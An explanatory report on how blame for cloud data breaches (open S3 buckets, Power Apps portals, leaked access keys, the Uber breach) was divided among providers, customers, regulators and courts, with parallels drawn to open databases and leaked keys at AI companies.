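# Who was blamed for cloud misconfiguration breaches, and what that predicts for AI

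## How cloud services divide security work, and how blame can be traced

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet. The company that rents these out, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, is the cloud provider, and the organisation that pays for them is the customer. The people whose data the customer holds, such as shoppers or patients, usually sign no contract with the provider. American law mostly calls these people consumers, and European law calls them data subjects.

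Between 2016 and 2026, many data leaks came from cloud systems. The immediate cause was often a stolen password, or a setting that the customer had chosen or never looked at. Provider and customer then disagreed about who was at fault. Companies that build AI systems and companies that use them have had much the same argument since 2024. The cloud disputes are older, and enough of them have gone through regulators and courts that there is a record of who was blamed.

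### What a customer rents

Customers can rent cloud services at three levels. At the lowest, infrastructure as a service, the provider splits a large physical computer into several virtual ones, each of which works like a separate computer that the customer can set up as it likes. At the next level, platform as a service, the provider runs a system such as a database or a file store, and the customer fills it with data. At the highest, software as a service, the customer's staff use finished software, such as an email or payroll program, in a browser. Storage exists at every level. AWS's file store, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets, and each bucket has settings that determine who may read it or write to it.

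A company's own servers used to sit behind a locked door and on a private network. Rented systems are often reachable from anywhere, so keeping strangers out depends mostly on logins and settings. A credential is whatever proves identity to a system. People mostly use passwords, while programs use access keys or tokens, which are long strings of characters that generally work for anyone who copies them. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. Permissions are the actions that a person or program may take once inside, such as reading a file, deleting a database or creating new accounts. A default is the setting a customer gets without choosing one.

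A misconfiguration is a setting that works as designed but grants more access than its owner intended. The standard example is a storage bucket that anyone on the internet can read, which is fine for the pictures on a public website but dangerous for passport scans. People can argue for so long about whose fault a leak was largely because nothing in the system is broken.

### Where the line runs

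Providers answer that argument with the shared responsibility model, under which they secure the service itself and customers secure what they put in it and how they set it up. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* describes this as AWS being responsible for security "of" the cloud and customers for security "in" the cloud.

The customer's share of the security work depends on what it rents. If a small shop rents a machine from AWS's EC2 service and runs its own database of shoppers' names, addresses and orders on it, AWS guards the building, the hardware and the software that divides the hardware among tenants. The shop is responsible for everything that runs on top of that, so it must install security updates for the operating system and the database program, set up the firewall (the filter that controls which outside computers may connect) and look after the passwords. If a thief gets in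 through a flaw that the shop forgot to patch, the failure was in the shop's share of the work.

Suppose the shop moves its records to S3, or to DynamoDB, a database that AWS runs. AWS now maintains and updates the operating system. The shop still has to decide how sensitive each kind of data is, choose among the encryption options and set the permissions, and one careless permission can expose all the records.

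The list is even shorter for finished software. Microsoft explains that customers of these services can configure only the application. But the shop still decides which staff accounts can export the full list of shoppers and whether staff log in with MFA. Microsoft lists four things that stay with the customer whatever it rents: data, endpoints (the laptops and phones that connect), accounts and access management. The customer's share therefore shrinks at each level but never reaches zero, and it still includes control over who gets in, which is what data thieves are after.

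The line between the provider's security duties and the customer's is less clear in practice than in the providers' charts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, acknowledges that where one side's duty ends "isn't always clear-cut" and that definitions vary with the type of service. Godfrey, a Google Cloud security director, says in ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* that the boundaries are too rigid, which leaves gaps between the two sides. Google Cloud's documentation describes its alternative, "shared fate", as working more closely with customers as they secure their systems, but still makes customers responsible for working out which controls they need.

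The shared responsibility model assigns security tasks, but the provider designs them. The provider decides which default settings the customer starts with, how plainly the screen warns that a bucket is public, and whether an administrator can force every colleague to use MFA. AWS's page on the model has no entry for the choice of defaults. Under the model, a customer that leaves a bad default in place has therefore failed at its task, while the provider has not failed at any task by choosing that default.

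### Five questions about blame

"Whose fault was it?" is too blunt a question for these cases, because it runs together several decisions by different people. It helps to ask five narrower ones:

1. Whom did the press, the provider or the customer publicly name as the cause?
2. Whom did regulators penalise?
3. Who paid, in court or in a settlement?
4. Whom did the contract make responsible?
5. Who changed the product or the practice?

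Suppose the shop's address file turns up on the open web. Reporters write about it within a day or two, and the records carry the shop's name. The provider may add that its service worked as designed. Months later, a regulator asks whether the organisation that held the data, usually the shop, took reasonable care of it. Shoppers who sue must show that somebody owed them a duty and that the leak harmed them, which is often hard when nobody can trace a particular fraud to a particular leak. In the United States, the defendant will probably file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the lawsuit early. A judge who denies it has found the claims plausible, not proved. Many suits then settle, which leaves fault undecided.

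When a shop's cloud data leaks, the contract it signed beforehand will normally make the shop responsible for the settings and cap what the provider owes. The provider's engineers may have noticed that many customers make the same mistake, and may change the default to prevent it. So a provider can be blamed in the press, pay nothing in court and still redesign its product without contradiction.

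A redesign is not necessarily an admission of fault, since companies also change products to please large buyers or to match a rival. Still, the fifth question bears most directly on who could have prevented the leak, and people arguing over shared responsibility tend to skip it.

### Is it nearly always the customer's fault?

*Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), an article published by the research and advisory firm Gartner, gives the industry's best-known answer: "Through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault." The article includes no count of incidents to support this forecast and no definition of a failure or of fault.

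Gartner had made the forecast before, with different numbers. IT World Canada's *Why cloud security is everyone's business* gives it as 95% through 2020. Civil Service World's *Clouds Are Secure*, a notice offering a free copy of a Gartner report from the telecoms company BT, gives it as at least 95% through 2022. The forecast was meant to calm nervous buyers. Panetta quotes the Gartner analyst Jay Heiser warning that exaggerated fears lead to lost opportunities, and advises technology chiefs to stop asking whether the cloud is secure and ask whether they are using it securely. This is reasonable advice. The number then circulated without this context, as in IBM's *Cloud security evolution*, which cites it under a heading about user error.

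The forecast period is over, so it is fair to compare the figure with investigators' counts. Two publications from 2026 are the most useful, and together they contain three samples.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) supplies two of these samples, both for the second half of 2025. One covers break-ins on Google's own cloud. The other covers cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, across the major cloud providers and finished-software services. The third sample comes from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), for which the telecoms company Verizon pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, in both rented systems and companies' own.

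| How the intruders got in, or what went wrong | Break-ins on Google's cloud, Jul–Dec 2025 | Mandiant's cloud cases, Jul–Dec 2025 | Breaches of all kinds, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | 44.5% | 2% | 31% |
| Weak, missing or stolen credentials | 27.2% | 21% | 13% |
| Misconfiguration | 21% | 7% | part of the 8% due to errors |
| Third party involved | no separate figure | 21% | 48% |

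The columns do not measure quite the same thing. Verizon's figures for software flaws and credentials leave out breaches caused by staff errors or by insiders abusing their access, and its third-party figure overlaps with the rows above it. The first two columns have the same publisher and cover the same six months, yet software flaws are the leading way in according to one and nearly the last according to the other. This is probably because the two samples include different kinds of cases. Google Cloud describes intruders who exploited newly published flaws within about 48 hours to install programs that mine cryptocurrency, an attack that suits automated scanning. Data was the target in 73% of Mandiant's cases, and a thief who wants a particular company's data often finds it easier to phone the help desk and pose as an employee than to find a software flaw.

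These figures fit the 99% claim but do little to test it. The four categories that Google Cloud lists for its own platform add up to 97.6%, and all four are the customer's responsibility: third-party software that the customer installed and didn't update, weak credentials, wrong settings, and control panels left open to the internet. Google Cloud adds that none of the software cases involved a breach of its core infrastructure. But the result could hardly have been different, because Google Cloud counted break-ins to its customers' accounts and also defined which security tasks belong to customers, which makes the claim close to true by definition.

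Misconfiguration fell from 29.4% of Google Cloud's incidents in the first half of 2025 to 21% in the second, and weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Google Cloud suggests that its safer defaults and stronger protection of credentials may be the reason. If so, Google could have prevented many of its customers' earlier failures.

These percentages alone don't support that conclusion. Software break-ins rose from 2.9% to 44.5% of incidents over the same period, which would shrink the combined share of the other kinds even if they were as common as before. Among the remaining incidents, misconfiguration rose from about 30% to about 38%. The samples may also be very small. The percentages look like fractions of 34 incidents in the first half and 81 in the second (one incident in 34 is 2.9%, and sixteen are 47.1%), and Google Cloud cautions that they reflect only a subset of what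 it observed.

Verizon's figures need similar care. Its category for errors covers letters sent to the wrong address and lost devices as well as misconfiguration, which it defines as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. Errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% and then 8%. In the same period, Verizon became better at gathering records of extortion and espionage campaigns in bulk, and its chapter on errors says that errors were slightly more frequent than the year before. Their share therefore probably fell because Verizon counted more breaches of other kinds. Misconfiguration is also easy to undercount, because security researchers find most of the open databases and Verizon admits that it does not know how often someone malicious had already copied the data unnoticed.

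Dividing responsibility between provider and customer works least well when a third party is involved. In 2025 thieves stole access tokens from Drift, a Salesloft application that customers had connected to their accounts at Salesforce, a provider of finished software for customer records. The thieves used the tokens to copy data in bulk from those accounts. Salesforce's systems worked as designed, and the customers had done nothing more unusual than connect a popular add-on. Verizon's coding rules do not settle who was responsible, because they count a partner as the responsible party only if it initiated the incident. This excludes a supplier whose stolen credentials let the attackers in.

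Verizon traces many of the year's well-publicised cloud incidents to missing MFA, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more permissions than they needed, all of which customers could have fixed. In one snapshot, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented infrastructure with MFA switched off. Yet Verizon also calls it "an almost impossible task" to make informed decisions about permissions under ordinary time pressure, because cloud systems offer so many fine-grained ones, and it complains that the screens for setting them are complex. Among suppliers whose cloud systems one research partner examined from the inside, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions, but about a month to fix half of the cases of missing or faulty MFA, a simpler problem.

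A former industry analyst, writing in Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), accepted the 99% figure as roughly right but drew the opposite lesson from it. He argued that if nearly all failures happen on the customer's side, something needs fixing, and asked whether those who built the cloud or those who use it have more money, knowledge and people to fix it. That seems the better reading. Most failed controls do belong to the customer under the model, but this is little evidence of who could have prevented the failure most cheaply.

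### What famous cases can show

None of these counts can answer the five questions. Verizon removes anything that identifies the victim from its records, so nobody can trace one of its 22,000 breaches to a fine, a lawsuit or a changed default. That takes named cases with documents: regulators' orders, court filings, contracts, and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. The cloud cases here were chosen because they have such documents and cover a range of causes. These causes include open storage, access keys left in program code, stolen passwords, and, in the 2023 email break-ins, a stolen signing key that belonged to the provider, Microsoft. Including only customers' mistakes would have made the 99% claim look true simply because of how the cases were chosen. The AI incidents had to meet the same test, though several are too recent for a final ruling.

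Famous cases like these are a poor guide to frequency. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, points out that even an ordinary breach is recorded only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed, and the incident reached one of the report's contributors in enough detail to count. A famous breach was usually also large, it involved a company that readers had heard of, and a regulator or law firm thought it worth pursuing. Famous cases therefore probably overstate how often anyone pays, and a leak at a shop with two thousand customers may lead only to an emailed apology.

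The famous cases show how blame is argued once someone pursues it: which excuses regulators accepted, how much the provider's terms counted in court, and how long a bad default stayed in place after the first warnings. One of the five answers also matters well beyond these cases, because when a provider changes a default after a public embarrassment, the new setting applies to customers who sign up afterwards, including the many that no reporter will write about.

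## Public storage buckets and open databases, 2017 to 2026

In the simplest kind of cloud leak, an organisation puts files or records at an internet address that anyone can read, and a stranger eventually opens it without having to break in. Security researchers are often the first to find the data, and they report it, so the argument is mostly about the access setting and who could have made it harder to get wrong.

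### How a private bucket becomes readable by anyone

Buckets in S3, Amazon's file store, are private by default. The best argument for holding customers responsible is that they have to open a bucket themselves, as a shop might do to let an outside accountant read its order files.

1. The shop creates the bucket. S3 attaches an access control list to it, with a single entry that gives the owner full control.
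2. The accountant asks for access. The shop could add an entry for the accountant's own AWS account, but that means finding a long string of letters and digits that identifies it. It is quicker to pick a group that AWS has defined in advance, such as "Authenticated Users" or "All Users".
3. The shop gives that group permission to read. On a bucket, this permission lets members of the group list the names of the files. On a file, it lets them open it.
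4. A stranger tries the bucket's web address, which is little more than the bucket's name with a standard Amazon ending. For a name that nobody uses, S3 returns an error saying so. For a private bucket, it returns "access denied". For an open one, it returns a list of the files.

The group names are easy to misread. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* explains that "All Users" means anyone in the world. "Authenticated Users" means anyone with an AWS account, and anybody can open one for free, but the name sounds as if it covers only people who have logged in to the shop's own systems.

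Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, had a bucket with this setting in 2017. UpGuard, which sells security monitoring and searches for exposed data, reported in *Cloud Leak* (2017) that the bucket held subscribers' names, addresses, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. Dow Jones confirmed that 2.2 million customers were affected. UpGuard put the number closer to 4 million but accepted that duplicate subscriptions might explain some of the difference. Whoever chose the setting may well have thought they were sharing the files with colleagues.

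However, this misreading probably explains only a minority of open buckets. In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (2018), Continella, Polino and colleagues examined about 13,000 buckets whose access lists outsiders could read, and found that only 1,647 granted any permissions to Authenticated Users. They suspected that AWS's web console, where customers manage their buckets, did not make the group easy to choose.

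Other causes of confusion are more ordinary. A customer can also make a bucket public with a policy, a rule written in code that can cover every file at once, so checking the bucket's access list may not be enough. Each file also has its own access list. Some buckets are public on purpose. An open bucket works for its owner exactly as a private one does, so no error message prompts anyone to check.

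### Verizon and NICE Systems, 2017

In 2017 a contractor left customer data from Verizon, the telecoms company that publishes the breach report discussed earlier, in an open bucket. NICE Systems, an Israeli firm that supplied call-centre software, was logging calls to Verizon's customer service line in a bucket called "verizon-sftp". On 8 June UpGuard found that anyone could download the logs, which went back to January and included names, addresses and phone numbers. NICE had masked most of the account PINs that Verizon used to verify callers, but one file alone contained 6,000 unmasked ones. A thief with a PIN could pose as the customer, take over the phone number and receive the login codes that other companies send to it. UpGuard told Verizon on 13 June, and the bucket stayed open until 22 June.

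Public blame was split between Verizon and its vendor, NICE. *Millions of Verizon customer records exposed in security lapse* (Whittaker, 2017) named Verizon in the headline and referred to NICE as an "Israeli technology company" in the first sentence. The Los Angeles Times reported that Verizon apologised to its customers and said none of the information had been lost or stolen. UpGuard faulted NICE for the storage setting and Verizon for giving sensitive data to a vendor that few of its customers had heard of, but did not fault Amazon.

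The companies also disagreed about the size of the leak. UpGuard extrapolated its figure of up to 14 million accounts from the daily average in the files it had downloaded. Verizon counted 6 million unique accounts. Unlike UpGuard, Verizon could see all the logs, so its figure is probably nearer the truth, although it also had a reason to prefer a lower one.

There seems to be no public record of a fine or settlement over the leak, so two of the five questions have no clear answer. Contractually, the shared responsibility model made NICE, as the AWS customer, responsible for the setting. Verizon's subscribers had no agreement with NICE. They dealt with Verizon, which had to apologise. Whether NICE later compensated Verizon depends on terms that neither company has published.

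In November 2017 Amazon added security features to S3, though nobody had penalised it for the leaks at Verizon, the consulting firm Accenture or the military contractor TigerSwan. SiliconANGLE's *After data leaks, Amazon beefs up security and encryption* (2017) linked the features to those leaks.

### What a regulator did about an open database

Regulators pursued some of the organisations that left data open. SkyMed, a US company that sells emergency travel plans, including air evacuation, left a cloud database with 130,000 membership records open to the internet. A security researcher found it in March 2019. In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, announced a complaint against SkyMed and a proposed settlement.

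The FTC said the records were in plain text and included names, dates of birth, home addresses and health information. It accused SkyMed of failing to take reasonable steps to protect them. According to the complaint, as quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, SkyMed "had no idea that the publicly accessible cloud database even existed" until the researcher wrote to the company.

If that allegation is right, SkyMed could not blame a confusing setting, because it had forgotten the database. The FTC's case was therefore about the company's general practices, and the FTC required it to set up a comprehensive information security program. The complaint was against SkyMed, which had collected the data and promised to look after it. Because the settlement dealt with SkyMed's practices, it did nothing to make it harder for other cloud customers to leave a database open.

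### How common open buckets were in 2018

Individual leaks are weak evidence of how often customers made the mistake. Continella and colleagues tried to measure it between February and June 2018, after a year of bad publicity. S3 buckets have no directory, so they generated about 8.6 million possible names from dictionary words, short combinations of letters and small misspellings, and tested which ones existed. They added names from the home pages of a million popular websites and from records of internet addresses. They found 240,461 buckets.

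Of these, 14.2% let anyone list the files, 11.4% contained files that anyone could read, and 2.7% let anyone add files. The researchers checked whether files were readable without opening them. To test whether anyone could add files, they left a short text file in the bucket that explained the problem to its owner.

The 14.2% is not a rate of mistakes. More than half of the 5.3 billion files in the listable buckets were .jpg images, many of them presumably there for websites to display. More worrying files were rarer. Judging by file names, 249 of the readable buckets contained copies of databases, 84 contained files of a type used for encryption keys, and five contained the files in which password managers store passwords. Some of these may also have been harmless test data.

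The writable buckets are much harder to excuse, since a public website needs visitors to read its files but rarely needs them to add any. Continella and colleagues found 175 websites that loaded images or other material from buckets that anyone could write to, and 39 where an attacker could have replaced code or documents. Attackers had already done this to a *Los Angeles Times* site, which in February 2018 was running a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency on readers' computers.

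The sample also over-represented buckets with names that are easy to guess. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2023) used techniques from password-guessing research to find buckets with less obvious names, and concluded that earlier scans had largely underestimated the problem.

After the 2018 scan, the researchers wanted to warn the owners of the open buckets, but a bucket's name is not publicly tied to a person or an email address. They gave their findings to Amazon, which notified the affected customers. This matters for the question of responsibility because outsiders could find the open buckets and owners could close them, but only Amazon could tell who owned each one.

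### What Amazon changed, and when

Robin Wood, a security researcher, had written about open buckets in 2011, as Continella and colleagues note. Amazon's main changes came from 2017 onwards.

| When | What Amazon did | Which buckets it protected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Emailed the owners of open buckets | Existing ones, if the owner acted |
| November 2017 | Put a "Public" label beside open buckets in the console | Any, if someone looked |
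| November 2018 | Launched Block Public Access | New ones made in the console, and others if the owner switched it on |
| April 2023 | Switched Block Public Access on, and access lists off, by default | All new ones, however the customer created them |

Amazon emailed customers about open buckets after the Dow Jones leak, according to iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets*. AWSInsider's *Yet Another Misconfigured Amazon S3 Bucket Exposes Dow Jones Customer Data* (2017) reported that Amazon asked customers to "promptly review" their buckets. AWS's *New Amazon S3 Encryption & Security Features* then introduced a label for exposed buckets, which also showed whether an access list or a policy was causing the exposure. The Next Web (2017) said the main problem the new features addressed was "lazy administrators".

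Block Public Access was a stronger measure because it overrides the settings that make buckets public. When it is on, S3 ignores access lists that grant public access and rejects new policies that would do so. An administrator can apply it to a whole account, so that one colleague's mistake does not expose a bucket. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* described the aim as preventing exposure through "a simple mistake or misunderstanding", a milder explanation than laziness.

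But in 2018 only buckets made in the console got the protection automatically. Larger companies often create buckets with scripts and other programs, and those buckets still came without it. Leaks continued. The security blogger christophetd listed 2021 leaks that involved a misconfigured S3 bucket, including one at the American craft retailer Hobby Lobby, and thought there had probably been many more.

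Amazon closed this gap more than four years later. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the safe settings would apply to every new bucket from April 2023, and AWS's *Heads-Up* confirmed on 27 April 2023 that they were in force in all regions. A customer who wants a public bucket must now remove the block and then grant access, so a single wrong choice no longer makes a bucket public.

The change probably took so long partly because a safer default would break some customers' scripts, which created public buckets on purpose. Amazon told them to check their code beforehand. The same concern probably explains why it did not change existing buckets, so a bucket that someone opened by accident in 2016 and forgot would have stayed open in 2023.

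AWS correctly says in its announcements that buckets have always been private by default. But for years, one wrong choice could make a bucket public, often without the person who made it noticing.

### Power Apps, 2021

Microsoft's Power Apps had less secure default settings. It lets organisations build websites, called portals, with little or no programming. A portal might let residents book a vaccination and let staff see the bookings. The records are stored in tables, and the portal shows selected records in lists.

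Table permissions control who can see what, and by default they would have kept anonymous visitors out. But a list ignored them unless the site's builder turned on "Enable Table Permissions" for that list, and the setting was off by default. If the builder left that setting off and turned on a data feed, which lets other programs fetch the list, anyone who knew the standard address format could download the records behind the list.

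An analyst at UpGuard noticed one such portal on 24 May 2021. The company then looked for more and found over a thousand open lists, not all of them sensitive, on a few hundred portals. It reported the pattern to Microsoft on 24 June, hoping Microsoft would check every portal and warn the owners. Five days later Microsoft closed the case, having decided the behaviour was "by design" (UpGuard, *By Design*, 2021).

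UpGuard's staff spent the next weeks contacting organisations. They notified 47 organisations, which had exposed 38 million records in total. They reached one New York City employee using contact details from a mutual friend. J.B. Hunt, a trucking company, had exposed more than 250,000 numbers formatted like US Social Security numbers. Indiana's health department had exposed records on about 750,000 people from its COVID-19 contact tracing. Microsoft had exposed 332,000 entries from a portal for payroll questions.

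Microsoft and Indiana each pointed to someone else. A Microsoft representative said that only a small subset of customers had set up portals in this way, according to Jercich's *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*. Indiana accused UpGuard of improperly accessing the data, although Indiana officials had signed a statement of the facts of the exposure. Indiana could not check who had downloaded the records until Microsoft supplied the access logs, which showed that nobody other than UpGuard had downloaded them.

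Microsoft did change the product. It released a tool that checks portals for open lists and announced that new portals would have table permissions on from the start. Microsoft's list of changes shows that, from the same release, a data feed on any site, new or old, would work only if the owner had set up table permissions for it. New sites became private by default in October 2022 and could no longer use these feeds. The permissions requirement for feeds was a firmer remedy than Amazon's because it applied to sites that customers had already built and inconvenienced those who relied on the old behaviour.

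### When a common mistake counts as a design fault

Microsoft had an arguable case in June 2021. Its documentation accurately described what the settings did and warned builders about sensitive data. The feature also had legitimate uses, such as letting a vaccination site publish its locations and available appointments. UpGuard agreed that the issue was "not strictly a software vulnerability", but argued that the remedy was to change Microsoft's code, and that calling a widespread loss of data a user error would allow the losses to continue.

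The number of affected customers is less useful for telling user error from bad design than the share who left the feed open, among customers who had private data and switched the feed on. Neither company published that share. Microsoft's remark about a small subset suggests that most customers managed well enough, but it doesn't give the share either. The 14.2% of S3 buckets that anyone could list is a similarly limited figure, because it includes many buckets whose owners wanted them open.

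Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had carried out security reviews of their portals and missed the problem. Microsoft's own teams missed it too. If trained reviewers and the product's maker both overlook a setting, it is hard to believe that more care by ordinary customers would have solved the problem. Who made the mistake is therefore better evidence than how many did. If a handful of unrelated organisations take reasonable care and still make the same mistake, that should be enough to oblige the provider to investigate, since only the provider can count the others that made it.

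A provider could reply that any product for sharing data will have users who share too much, and that organisations should supervise their staff. In CRN's *Microsoft Makes Power Apps Changes Following ‘Sensitive Data’ Exposure*, Robert Keblusek of Sentinel Technologies, a firm that works with Microsoft's products, said that organisations need strong governance and also that "you've got to protect users from themselves". The two positions are compatible. SkyMed needed better governance, since no default setting would have reminded its staff that the database existed. The Power Apps customers mostly needed lists that enforced the permissions on the underlying tables.

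The timing in the Power Apps case is awkward for Microsoft. UpGuard's report on 24 June already described a pattern across many portals, including government ones. The main change over the following weeks was that large organisations, including Microsoft, learned that their own data was exposed.

### Open databases at AI companies

AI companies store chat logs and keys in ordinary databases, and they have made the same mistakes with them as other companies. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a cheap and capable AI model. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, checked its defences from the outside and within minutes found a database that anyone could use without a password.

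DeepSeek was running ClickHouse, an open-source database program, under its own web addresses. A visitor could type commands into a browser page and receive the contents. Wiz reported that one table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025 onwards, which included users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Visitors had full control over the database, beyond being able to read it. Wiz said an outsider might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on the configuration, but it did not try this.

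According to Wiz, as reported by Fortune (2025), DeepSeek had failed to secure its own database. DeepSeek promptly closed the access after Wiz told it. Because DeepSeek had both trained the model and operated the database, the usual argument between provider and customer did not arise. The users whose chats were in the logs had not configured anything. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks of AI products often come from the systems around the model, which fits this case, since the model played no part in the leak.

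Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (AI models with tools that let them act on other systems), exposed its database in early 2026 in a way that looks more like the Power Apps case. It stored its data with Supabase, a service that provides ready-made databases for websites. Supabase gives each site a key that identifies the project and is safe to publish if the owner has also set up Row Level Security, rules that decide which records each visitor may see. Without those rules, anyone with the key can access the whole database. Moltbook's web page contained the key, as Supabase intends, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found that the rules were missing.

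Anyone on the internet could read Moltbook's database and write to it. According to Fortune (2026), the exposed data included thousands of private messages, more than 35,000 email addresses and the keys of 1.5 million agents. SecurityBrief Asia put the number of addresses at about 30,000 and reported that users had shared keys to other companies' services, including OpenAI's, in the messages. Wiz said that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and that the network was largely people running fleets of bots.

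Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, and Moltbook secured the database. Wiz called the cause a misconfiguration, which makes it Moltbook's responsibility under the shared responsibility model. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, drew attention to how Schlicht had built the site. "Vibe coding" means having an AI system write the code from a description of the program, and Schlicht had said publicly that he "didn't write one line of code" for Moltbook.

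At Dow Jones and Indiana's health department, a person set up the storage and could have read the documentation. At Moltbook, an AI tool wrote the software, and quite possibly no person ever decided whether Row Level Security should be on. The case against Schlicht is still strong, because he launched the site without having anyone check it. But a warning in the documentation or a label in a console works only if a person sees it, and the supplier of the coding tool now helps determine the customer's settings.

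## Access keys left in code, from Uber to AI services

A private storage bucket can still leak if a stranger gets a key to it. Programs need keys because nobody is there to type a password when, for example, a shop's website fetches order files. The shop's developer creates an access key in the provider's console and gives it to the program. An AWS key consists of an identifier, which usually begins with AKIA, and a longer secret. Anyone who has both can do whatever the key's permissions allow, and AWS does not normally require multi-factor authentication.

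### How keys leak, and how quickly a thief can find them

The quickest way to give a program an access key is to paste the key into its code. Developers usually keep code in a repository, a folder that records every change, and many keep their repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A developer who uploads the code uploads the key with it, and if the repository is public, anyone can read both. Deleting the key from the code afterwards does little, because the repository's history still contains it. The developer has to cancel the key and create a new one.

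In *How Bad Can It Git* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves made the first large measurement of keys leaked in code. From October 2017 to April 2018 they searched new uploads to GitHub for the distinctive key formats of 11 companies, including Amazon and Google. They also searched a snapshot of 13% of the site's open-source repositories. They found about 200,000 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. Splitting a key into two parts gave little protection, because at least 80% of the newly uploaded files that contained one part had a matching part within five lines.

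The researchers also tested how long a developer has to correct the mistake. Once a minute for a day, they uploaded a known piece of text and timed how long GitHub's search took to return it, which was a median of 20 seconds. A thief could find a key that quickly, though thieves may usually take longer. The search was free, and the researchers needed only one account to see almost every relevant upload. Developers removed about 6% of the leaked secrets within an hour, but 81% were still there after 16 days.

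Meli and colleagues estimated that 94% of leaked service keys were sensitive, but they checked only Amazon keys by hand and assumed the rest were similar. More than two-fifths of the secrets in the study were Google API keys, which programs use to call Google's services, and Google was telling developers at the time that many of these keys were safe to publish. A large part of the total was therefore probably harmless in 2018, although some of those keys later became dangerous.

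The best-known recent counts come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked keys and so benefits from alarming numbers. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% in a year. But the number of commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 43%, so the average commit was slightly less likely to contain a secret. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, which alone would have raised the count. Thieves have more keys to find, but the figures are not evidence that developers have become more careless.

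Leaks of keys for AI services grew faster. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these keys, up 81%, though they made up only about 4% of all the secrets it found. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits that developers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, but the gap had closed by December. GitGuardian holds the developers responsible because they decide what to upload. But it also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and noted that popular setup guides often recommend putting keys there, so some of those developers were following instructions.

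Many owners never cancel a leaked key. Of the working keys that GitGuardian found in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Uber, 2016

In 2014 an intruder accessed Uber's data with an AWS key that one of the company's engineers had posted on GitHub. Other intruders did much the same thing in 2016, while the FTC was still investigating the first breach.

This time the key was in a private repository. According to the FTC, Uber's engineers reached the company's repositories through their own GitHub accounts, generally tied to personal email addresses. Uber did not require MFA or forbid engineers to reuse passwords. The intruders said they had logged in with passwords exposed in other companies' breaches. They found an AWS key in plain text and used it for a month to copy unencrypted files from Uber's S3 storage. The files included 25.6 million names and email addresses and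 the driver's licence numbers of 600,000 people in the United States. Keller and Heckman's *Uber Agrees to Expanded Settlement with FTC* puts the number of people affected worldwide at about 57 million.

Uber's key management made the damage worse. According to ZwillGen's summary, the FTC alleged that Uber had let all its programs and engineers share one AWS key with full control over all the data in its AWS systems. If each program had had its own key with narrow permissions, someone who stole one would have reached much less data.

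Uber learned of the breach in November 2016 and hid it for a year. The FTC alleged that the company paid the intruders $100,000 through its "bug bounty" program, which was meant to reward researchers who report flaws (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2018). Uber told neither consumers nor the FTC, although the FTC was investigating a very similar breach at the time (WSGR Data Advisor, 2018).

| When | Who acted | What they did |
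|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | FTC | Expanded its 2017 settlement with Uber, without a fine |
| September 2018 | All 50 US states and Washington, DC | Settled with Uber for $148 million |
| November 2018 | British and Dutch data protection regulators | Fined Uber £385,000 and €600,000 |
| December 2018 | French data protection regulator | Fined Uber €400,000 |
| October 2022 | Federal jury in San Francisco | Convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony |
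| March 2025 | Federal appeals court | Upheld Sullivan's conviction |

Regulators penalised Uber, and Uber paid. Much of the punishment was for keeping the breach quiet. The states' case rested largely on laws that require companies to tell people about a breach promptly, and MediaPost reported that the FTC's new terms exposed Uber to civil penalties if it failed to disclose another one. Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan over the key. He had argued that the payment to the hackers was a legitimate bounty, and he received three years' probation.

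Amazon appears in the public account mainly as the place where the data was stored. The FTC charged Uber with failing to provide reasonable security for what it kept there. In its revised complaint, the FTC named S3 and noted that customers can set access controls on each bucket, which implies that Uber could have protected its files. The FTC's press release refers to a "third-party cloud provider". Amazon had lost nothing of its own, unlike Microsoft in 2023, when intruders used one of Microsoft's signing keys. AWS's standard terms also make customers responsible for activity under their accounts.

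The fifth question, who changed the product or practice, is harder to answer. The FTC required Uber to run a privacy programme and undergo outside audits, but these requirements did not help other companies whose engineers reused passwords. GitHub could help them, and in 2023 it began requiring multi-factor authentication from people who contribute code.

### Providers take over some of the work

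GitHub was slower to accept responsibility for leaked keys. Reaves, who worked on the 2019 study, told Sophos News (2019) that GitHub had taken down its search tool in 2013 after people used it to find secret keys, then soon relaunched it with the same functions. Even so, Reaves thought "the burden is on developers not to post secrets to public repositories", because GitHub would find it very difficult to censor every possible secret.

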